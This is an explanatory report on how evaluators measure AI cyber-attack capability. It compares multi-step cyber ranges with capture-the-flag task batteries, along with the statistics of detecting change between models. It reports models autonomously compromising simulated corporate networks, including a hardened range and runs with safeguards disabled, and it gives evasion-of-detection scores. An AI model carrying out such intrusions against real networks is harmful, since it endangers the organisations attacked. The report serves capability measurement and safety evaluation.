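# Tracking dangerous AI capabilities over time and across developers: end-to-end scenarios compared with component test batteries

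## What end-to-end scenarios and component batteries are, and what a fair comparison needs

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model could do serious harm, or help a person do it, in areas such as cyber attack and biology. Government institutes, AI developers and independent laboratories run them, often before a model's release. The two main designs are end-to-end scenarios and component batteries. In an end-to-end scenario, a model, or a person using one, must complete a whole harmful project, from its starting conditions to its final objective. A component battery is a set of separate, shorter tasks, each testing one skill that such a project would need.

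Evaluators run these tests on one model after another and treat differences in score as differences in capability. Whether they are right to do so depends on the tests' design and how they ran them.

### Two tests from one institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses both designs for cyber security. Its component battery has 96 "narrow cyber tasks" at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the tasks cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its finished form), web exploitation and cryptography. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest correspond to ten or more years of experience in the field.

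The usual format is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained exercise in which the model must break into a vulnerable system and recover a hidden string of text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's own tests, Ghanem (2025) explained that CTFs are attractive because a computer can grade an attempt by checking whether the string matches. The drawback is that partial progress earns no credit.

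AISI's end-to-end scenarios are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and the evaluators count how many steps it completes.

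The steps of a range depend on one another, unlike the tasks of a battery. A model that fails one CTF can still attempt the next, but a model that gets stuck in a range never reaches the later steps, so the evaluators learn nothing about its skill at them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model failed to complete a range built around industrial control systems. It had stalled in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

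In return, a range tests whether an attacker can work through a larger network, which a battery leaves out. Most CTFs, as Ghanem described them, involve a handful of machines that can all reach each other. In a larger network, an attacker has to explore, backtrack, and carry a discovery from one part to another. Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with AI developers and governments, observes in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they must combine those tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. In biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, similarly found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a small circular piece of DNA) but struggled to design the whole plasmid, for example by joining the sequences in the wrong order.

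An end-to-end scenario can still be unrealistic. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

### Why evaluators keep measuring

One reason is that the large AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to further assessment or stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the thresholds for cyber security and found that they are typically variations on two criteria. A model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps people with little expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks, or if it can conduct a whole attack without human intervention.

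A developer cannot tell when a model crosses such a line without testing each new model. The Forum also suggests comparing a new model with a reference model to see whether it represents a material change. Even a decision about a single model may therefore depend on a comparison with an earlier one.

Governments want to know how fast frontier AI is advancing. AISI tracks progress to inform how governments prepare, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. A revision that large matters to anyone planning defences, and it rests entirely on differences between the scores of successive models. In the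 United States, federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

These purposes call for two kinds of comparison. A comparison over time sets a developer's new model against its older ones, or this year's best model against last year's. A comparison between developers sets models from different companies against each other at one date. Comparisons over time tend to fail because the test ages, as solutions reach the internet, scores approach full marks, and the evaluators change their tools. At a single date the test is equally old for every model, and comparisons usually fail because each company has tested its own model in its own way. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers use unstandardised methods to prepare their models for CTFs, which makes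 the published results hard to compare.

AISI uses both narrow tasks and ranges to measure how many months open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. That lag is the time defenders have before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI estimates it by finding the older closed model that a newer open one matches. For GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, the lag was four months on the narrow tasks and almost seven on the ranges. AISI treats the range figure as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

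### What goes into a score

A score is the joint product of three things: the model's capability, the tasks, and the test conditions, meaning everything other than the tasks that affects the result. In shorthand:

score = *f*(capability, tasks, conditions)

A difference between two models' scores reflects capability alone only if the other two terms match or the evaluator can correct for the mismatch. The conditions matter a great deal for AI models.

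A model's results can depend on its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are the fragments, often shorter than a word, in which models process text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could move it across a capability threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

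A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold.

Two results for "the same model" may not be comparable, because one name can cover several checkpoints, or saved versions. After publishing its first results for Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint. It later reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier one. Results also depend on safeguards, the measures a developer uses to block misuse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe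 what the public could get from those OpenAI models.

Then there is the number of attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This formula stretches some differences and squeezes others:

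| Success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in five |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 80% | over 99.9% |

Switching from average success rate to pass@5 can widen a 15-point gap between two weak models to about 45 points and shrink a 30-point gap between two strong ones to 3. For its narrow tasks, AISI plots the average success rate over five attempts, so those results are not directly comparable with pass@5 scores.

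Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's best performance by trying different prompts, better tools or larger budgets. It is the hardest condition to describe because it consists of choices about most of the others.

### Four requirements

For a difference in scores to count as a difference in capability, then:

1. The tasks must be the same, or the evaluator must be able to link them, which means putting scores from different tests on one scale by statistical methods.
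2. The test conditions must be the same, or the evaluator must know their effect.
3. The models must not have met the tasks before.
4. The tasks must be neither far too easy nor far too hard for the models under comparison.

AISI used only 70 of its 96 tasks when it compared open and closed models, so that the scores would be comparable with historical ones. This is a simple way to keep the tasks in a battery the same, because dropping some does not change the rest. A range is probably harder to trim this way, since a change to one machine can alter the route to everything behind it.

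Keeping conditions the same raises a harder problem, because an equal token budget does not affect all models equally. To make its time horizons comparable, AISI holds the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. But newer models get more out of extra tokens. AISI found that for models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The speed of progress that AISI measures therefore depends partly on the budget it chose. Its remedy is to publish a curve of scores against budget, so that readers can compare two models at any budget both have had. In the Mythos Preview evaluation, however, the older GPT-4o had run on The Last Ones with at most 10 million tokens and the newest models with 100 million, so the curves can be compared only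 up to 10 million.

Fairness may not require identical conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of ten governmental members including the UK, the US and the EU, recommends that grading always be uniform. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about that model's abilities. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually do want the upper limit, which suggests that equal effort is a better standard than equal settings. But effort is difficult to measure, and outsiders can rarely check it. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and so probably understates their abilities slightly. There is also little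 settled practice to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency released in January 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

The rule that models must not already know the tasks is meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model scores higher because it saw the test, its solution or close copies in training, or looked them up during the run. Public capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are especially prone to this because people compete in them and post their solutions online. A later model has had more opportunity to see this material than an earlier one, so contamination can be mistaken for progress. Two developers' models may also have seen different amounts of it, and an outside evaluator seldom knows how much.

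A test is saturated when the strongest models all score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. A task that every model fails can't rank them either. The requirements for a fair comparison can also conflict. AISI's token cap keeps conditions constant but lowers scores. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are so high that time horizons can't be calculated. Similarly, an evaluator who leaves a test unchanged for years can compare every model on it, but the solutions have time to leak and models have time to outgrow it. Replacing the test addresses both problems but interrupts the series of comparable results.

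### What evaluators disagree about

Some evaluators are dissatisfied with fixed sets of tasks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its AI agents, with additional training and human expertise, had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, and its experience concerns only public benchmarks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also argues that evaluations must go beyond CTFs and include active defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces a set of openly available ranges and argues that such ranges are becoming necessary for observing offensive capability under realistic and reproducible conditions.

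Irregular accepts much of the complaint and agrees that high scores have made many established benchmarks less informative about the strongest models. But in *FrontierCyber*, which introduces its tests on real systems, it maintains that controlled benchmarks "remain essential because they are repeatable, scoped, and objectively assessed". Such benchmarks can still measure specific skills, compare smaller models and detect when a model has got worse. Hunting for unknown flaws in live software gives stronger evidence of danger, but the outcome depends on the choice of system, the timing, the operator and luck. Once a flaw is public, finding it is also no longer a clean test.

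The disagreement is narrower than the word "useless" implies. Slater mainly worries about whether a test shows that a model could do something dangerous in a real environment, and a battery can rank models consistently without answering that question. Irregular is concerned with whether anyone can rerun the test and get a comparable score. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which presents a method for scoring multi-stage attacks, calls for scenario-based benchmarks alongside harder task-specific ones.

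## How well each design can detect a change in capability

An evaluator comparing a new model with its predecessor wants the score to change if, and only if, the model has improved. The test's design affects both how much the score changes for a given gain in skill and how much it varies by chance.

### How a chain of steps turns skill into a score

Take a scenario with *n* steps in a fixed order. Suppose the model passes each step with probability *p*, gets one try at each, and stops at its first failure. Its chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. Its chance of completing at least *k* steps is *p*ᵏ, and adding up these chances from the first step to the last gives the average number of steps completed:

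expected steps = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ = *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*)

For 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, this gives:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 73% | 27.2 |

When a model's success rate on each step of an attack rises from 80% to 90%, its failure rate halves. The share of attacks it finishes rises by only about three points, which is too little to detect in a handful of runs. A rise from 95% to 98% increases that share by 33 points. The number of steps completed shows improvement at lower success rates, more than doubling between 80% and 90%.

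All-or-nothing scoring is therefore informative only within a narrow range of skill. The chance of finishing this scenario is between 10% and 90% only when the success rate per step, *p*, is between about 93% and 99.7%. If a battery tested the same steps as separate tasks, its average score would equal *p*, so a one-point gain in *p* would raise the score by one point at any level of skill.

Low scores also bunch together on simulated networks. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,148 automatically built ranges, each requiring three break-ins in sequence. When the models knew only the entry address and the objective, the best finished 15.4% of the ranges and the worst 4.5%, a gap of 11 points. When they also had the network layout, the target services, their known vulnerabilities and the required credentials, the gap was 32 points (55.7% against 23.5%).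 Some of the wider gap may reflect familiarity with published vulnerabilities. Partial credit made little difference in chains this short, as the top two models were 14.5 points apart on finished attacks and 13.4 on average progress.

The formula also explains why small gains in reliability can look dramatic on long tasks. A model with 98% success per step has an even chance of finishing a chain of about 34 steps, while one with 99% success has an even chance of finishing about 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about language models generally. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time roughly fitted results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares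 the chance of success.

### Retries, other routes and hard steps

Real attacks are more forgiving than this chain in some ways and less so in others.

A model can usually retry a failed step. If it gets three independent tries at each step, and failed tries do no harm, its chance of passing the step follows the pass@k formula. A model with 70% success per try then passes each step 97% of the time and finishes all 32 steps about 42% of the time. Without retries, it would almost never finish. At 60% per try, it finishes about 12% of the time with retries. Retries move the steep part of the curve to a lower level of skill but don't remove it. They also use up tokens, so whether a model finishes starts to depend on its token budget.

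Alternative routes have much the same effect as extra attempts, since two independent ways past an obstacle give a model two chances to get past it. Irregular builds its scenarios around attack trees, which are diagrams showing the branches and the conditions each one depends on. Branches complicate step counting because a model that finds a shortcut may complete fewer of the listed steps than one that takes a longer route and gets stuck.

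End-to-end scenarios are worst at detecting a change in capability when their steps differ in difficulty. The chance of finishing is the product of the separate probabilities of passing each step, so it can never exceed the chance of passing the hardest one. Suppose a model passes 31 of the 32 steps 99% of the time but the twelfth only 5% of the time. It finishes about 4% of its runs, roughly the same as a model with 90% success on every step, though the two have very different abilities. Now suppose a second model is just as good as the first up to and including step twelve but passes each later step only half the time. The first completes about 11.2 steps on average and the second about 10.4. The gap is small because few runs of either model get past step twelve to the steps where they differ.

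In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a result like this doesn't show whether a model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

Raising *p* from a battery to the *n*th power doesn't reliably predict the success rate on a whole scenario. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain most of the drop. Arithmetic is very different from hacking, but the result shows that a step can become harder just because it is part of a longer task.

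In Jiang and colleagues' ranges, the error is in the opposite direction. Their best model, Kimi-K3, achieved the first break-in 73.8% of the time. Cubing that rate predicts 40% success over three break-ins, but the model achieved 55.7%. This is probably because the ranges differ in difficulty, so runs that get past the first break-in are disproportionately on the easier ranges. Zhao proves more generally that when tasks differ in difficulty, the curve of success against task length can't establish whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. To find out, evaluators have to record what happens during each task.

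### Are sudden jumps real?

A steep scoring curve can make steady improvement look abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. If the chance of getting each part of an answer right rises smoothly, a rule that credits only wholly correct answers will still produce a sudden rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted results on continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves.

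Later work has found sudden jumps in capability that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests using the probability that models assigned to the right answer, and the tipping point remained. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models are trained identically except for their random starting point, some can improve suddenly and others gradually. This study used toy models and partly retrained ones because training many large models from scratch costs too much.

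A jump in finished attacks is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in skill, because the chain formula would produce one even if skill improved gradually. Evaluators can check whether step counts and battery scores jumped too. Time horizons are a poor choice for this check, even when they come from a battery. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that under the simple chain model, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to one divided by the error rate per step, so it exaggerates differences between the most capable models much as a long scenario does.

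The jump still matters. A victim cares whether the attack succeeds, so a model whose success rate rises from 19% to 52% is more dangerous even if its underlying skill rose by only three points.

### How much scores vary by chance

In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI ran most models ten times on The Last Ones. If two models each succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or about 22 percentage points. This is the typical size of a gap produced by chance. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 44 points here. A true difference of 44 points would produce a significant result only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 63 points.

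The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, with three and six successes in ten, are well short of this. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.37, meaning that two equally capable checkpoints would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these counts are too small to establish that. Telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one with 80% reliability takes about 42 runs of each model. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 42 runs would cost about $3,600 per model. That seems affordable for a government institute, at least for models at that price.

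A jump from no successes in ten to ten in ten is clear evidence of a change, with a *p*-value of about 0.00001 on Fisher's test. But the change may be smaller than it looks. By the usual 95% standard, no successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and ten in ten with one as low as 74%. In the simple 32-step chain, those rates correspond to about 96% and 99% success per step.

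If an attack can't be completed by guessing, one success proves that a model can do it, without any comparison to another model. AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. This shows that the checkpoint can solve the range, even though the difference from a model that failed all ten attempts would not be statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that one success on a very hard problem can be highly informative, but that models usually fail such problems, which teaches the evaluator almost nothing.

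Batteries do better here, partly because they have more tasks and partly because they allow paired comparison. When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their success rates task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because models tend to find the same tasks hard, and the shared difficulty cancels out. Miller's formula for the smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is:

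δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n]

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and ω² measures how much the true difference between models A and B varies from task to task. The σ² terms measure how much each model's results vary between attempts at the same task, and the K terms are the numbers of attempts per task.

If the part in round brackets is 0.09, the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. This would happen if the two models tied on 90% of the tasks and, on the other 10%, the new model always succeeded and the old one always failed. With 70 tasks, the number in AISI's comparison, an observed difference of 7 points would then be significant, and a true difference of 10 points would be detected 80% of the time. For the ten-run scenario, the corresponding figures were 44 and 63 points.

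The standard deviation of 0.3 is an assumption, and if it were 0.5, the 7 points would rise to 12. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, show how much the method matters. For a difference to be detectable, two typical models had to be 11 points apart when Wang ignored the pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated attempts.

### Why one scenario is not enough

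The calculations for the scenario treat it as the only one of interest. But an evaluator who reports that a model has become better at attacking networks means networks in general, and The Last Ones is only one network. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which is the variation between a model's attempts at the same task, from data noise, which comes from choosing these tasks rather than other equally suitable ones. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise. With a single scenario, the evaluator can't even estimate data noise, because the task never varies.

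Suppose the true gap between two models varies from one scenario to another with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that single runs are as unpredictable as a coin toss. The standard error of the measured gap is then roughly as follows:

| Runs per model | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 10 runs | 37 points |
| 1 scenario, 1,000 runs | 30 points |
| 10 scenarios, 1 run each | 24 points |
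| 10 scenarios, 10 runs each | 12 points |

Ten runs spread over ten scenarios are better for detecting a change in capability than a thousand runs of one. Evaluators rarely have ten scenarios because experts have to build most ranges by hand. AISI said it left its ranges out of its published time horizon estimates because it had only two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same constraint in ordinary software testing, where three repeats of five tasks still gave only five paired observations. If the differences between two models' scores on five scenarios have a standard deviation of 30 points, the models' average scores must be about 37 points apart for the gap to be statistically significant. With two scenarios, the threshold exceeds 100 points, so no result could reach it.

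Automatic construction may ease the shortage. Jiang and colleagues' 1,148 ranges contain 287 distinct attack chains, each set in four networks of different sizes. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 287 than to 1,148, but that is still far more than two. However, every chain has only three links, all drawn from published vulnerabilities.

Results on ranges also seem to vary more between runs than results on short tasks do. *AgentCyberRange* reports high run-to-run variance on its networks. On longer machine-learning projects, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of the tested configurations finished in some runs but not in others, and the share ranged from 18% to 72% across projects.

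### How many tasks a battery really has

A battery has a milder version of the same problem. Its tasks are often related, because designers who build one vulnerable web server tend to make variants of it. A model that can carry out the shared exploit solves every variant, so together they provide little more information than one task.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the error calculated as if the questions were independent. METR's software tasks are also grouped. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in 79 families, and METR gives large families less weight because tasks in the same family are related.

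If *n* tasks come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have correlation ρ, a standard approximation is that the battery provides as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent tasks. Seventy tasks in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 32 independent tasks, which raises the 7-point threshold to about 10 points.

Repeated attempts at one task are even more alike. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so its results varied on only 35. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks therefore provide much less information than 350 independent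 observations would.

This stability does help an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has changed on these particular tasks, because it makes rerunning a battery precise. In the same experiment, the total score varied from run to run by about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.75 under the usual formula for independent trials.

Adding more tasks of the same kind eventually stops helping. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a test's ranking of models would hold up under new conditions. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected figure from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding unlimited similar tasks, without a wider range of scaffolds, raised it by at most about 0.1. A cyber battery made up only of web exploits would presumably have the same limit.

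Evaluators often skip these calculations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reported standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that typical ones are 40 to 60% too low. AISI does better on its time horizons, where it resamples both tasks and runs to calculate error bands.

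### Low, middle and high capability

The table uses the chain model to compare the designs, showing roughly how much testing an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting various improvements. The scenario has 32 equal steps without retries, and the battery consists of unrelated tasks as hard as those steps. The figures assume that the new model solves every task the old one did and some more, which is the best case for a paired comparison.

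| Success per step or task | Scenario runs per model, finished attacks only | Scenario runs per model, counting steps | Battery tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 80% | 10,000 | 80 | 70 |
| 80% to 90% | 240 | 30 | 70 |
| 90% to 95% | 60 | 35 | 150 |
| 95% to 98% | 30 | 30 | 250 |
| 98% to 99% | 90 | 105 | 780 |

At low capability, counting finished attacks can't detect a change. Counting steps makes the scenario somewhat more sensitive, but only to changes in the skills that the early steps require. The battery detects changes better and uses far fewer tokens. At AISI's limits of 2.5 million tokens per task and 100 million per range run, 70 battery tasks use fewer tokens than two range runs.

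The scenario is most useful in the middle of the table, where success per step is high enough for some attacks to finish and each further gain greatly increases how many do. Counting steps no longer has an advantage over counting finished attacks in this range, because both counts vary so much between runs. Even here, an evaluator needs about 30 runs per model, three times AISI's usual number, to detect a change in success per step from 95% to 98%.

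At high capability, scores on a battery of this difficulty are already close to the maximum. The battery could still detect a change from 98% to 99% with 780 tasks, which would use fewer tokens than 90 full range runs, but someone would have to write those tasks. The scenario makes the few remaining failures easier to detect because their effect accumulates over many steps. However, a model that succeeds at 99.9% of steps already finishes the scenario 97% of the time, and only a longer or harder scenario will reveal further progress.

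The table understates what batteries can detect in one respect. A real battery contains tasks of many difficulties and can keep measuring progress as long as some of them are still hard. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) treats the chance of solving a task as an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. A task is most informative near the middle of that curve, where the model succeeds about half the time. AISI's 70 tasks include 18 for technical non-experts, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 for experts. This spread lets the battery measure a wide range of ability, but if two models differ only on the expert tasks, only those eight tasks help to distinguish them. With the same standard deviation as before, the models' scores on those eight would have to be about 25 points apart for the battery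 to detect the difference.

The table understates the value of scenarios because it doesn't count their ability to test whether a model can combine its skills. If a new model knows no more than the old one but is better at keeping track of a long operation, its battery scores may not change, however many tasks the battery has. Only a scenario could detect that improvement, and the evaluator would need several different scenarios to show that it wasn't limited to one network.

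## Rerunning a simulated network attack on successive models

Testing each new model on the same cyber range seems the most direct way to follow progress, because the network stays the same. AISI has done this with The Last Ones and has built harder ranges as models began to finish it. Its published results run from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, though much besides the model changed over that period.

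### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, AISI published results for nine models on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best of the older models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten runs.

The individual runs can't have shown the steady improvement that the averages suggest. Mythos Preview seems usually to have stalled not far beyond Opus 4.6's average and occasionally to have completed the whole attack. Its three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, which leaves an average of about 18 for each of the other seven. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because it leaves out that model's three best runs and none of Opus 4.6's.

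In April, Mythos Preview did not solve Cooling Tower, the range built around industrial control systems. The newer checkpoint that AISI tested later that spring solved it in three of ten attempts and finished The Last Ones in six of ten. AISI commented that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release. Each result in a series like this therefore needs a checkpoint and a test date as well as a model name.

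OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to the same post. The news site gentic.news had earlier reported two of ten in its coverage of AISI's evaluation. With only ten runs, a difference of one changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

### Unequal runs and budgets

AISI did not give the nine models in its April results the same number of runs or the same token budget:

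| Models | Runs behind the average, up to 10 million tokens | Runs behind the average, from 10 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | none |

The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is sound in this respect, since both had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, but ten runs is a small sample. Mythos Preview reached 32 steps in three runs and averaged 18 in the other seven, which implies a standard deviation of at least 7 steps. If Opus 4.6's runs varied as much, the six-step gap between the models' averages is of borderline statistical significance.

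The curves for older models are less reliable. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used. For four of the models, that average covers 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five after that. If 15 runs average eight steps at 10 million tokens, and the five that continue average ten, the line rises by two steps even though no run has progressed. AISI also shades the area between each model's best and worst run. Five runs usually have a narrower spread than fifteen, so the shading tends to shrink where the average becomes less certain.

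The two oldest models had no realistic chance of finishing, because they stopped at 10 million tokens and finishing has always taken at least 30 million. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so its average of 22 steps is probably below what it could reach with more tokens.

The differences in number of runs and budget matter most for estimating how fast performance on long runs has improved, because each model in the older half of that trend had either five runs or none.

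### Zero Energy

In its April post, AISI warned that ranges without defences, such as The Last Ones, would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI reported results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, which serve the corporate, management and research networks. The protections include automated security software on the machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that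 comes with hacking tools, and has no login credentials for the company's network. It has to recover the research network's main administrator password hash, which is a scrambled form of the password.

The largest difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that a model attacking Zero Energy had to find a way in that nobody had planted. AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak route.

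AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Press coverage focused on 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The fastest of twelve runs is a poor measure to track over time, because more runs tend to produce a faster best time.

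The Astra models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way on its ranges before. This behaviour makes it less likely that the models simply recognised a known weakness and applied a known exploit.

### How large was the change?

Going from no successes to success in every completed run is strong evidence that newer models are much better at attacking this network. OpenAI rates the GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cyber security, the top level in its safety framework. One criterion for that level is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support the rating.

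It is much harder to tell how much the underlying skill changed. All three models scored at the floor or the ceiling, and a modest gain in reliability can move an all-or-nothing score on a long attack from one to the other. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested two of the same models on short tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100% on network attacks, 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 51% and 52% on evading detection. The gap between the two models is 100 points on Zero Energy but 1 to 15 points on Irregular's tasks. Irregular's scores for the first two skills were close to the ceiling, so they probably understate the gap there, but the evasion scores left plenty of room for improvement and barely differed.

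The Zero Energy range had no security team watching the network and no human or AI response to an intrusion, so it didn't test the one skill of the three in which Irregular saw no improvement. With active defenders, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra might have been smaller.

Some of the gap may also be unrelated to model generation. Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line. If Sol was already the cheaper line at GPT-5.6, AISI compared a cheaper older model with more expensive newer ones. AISI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

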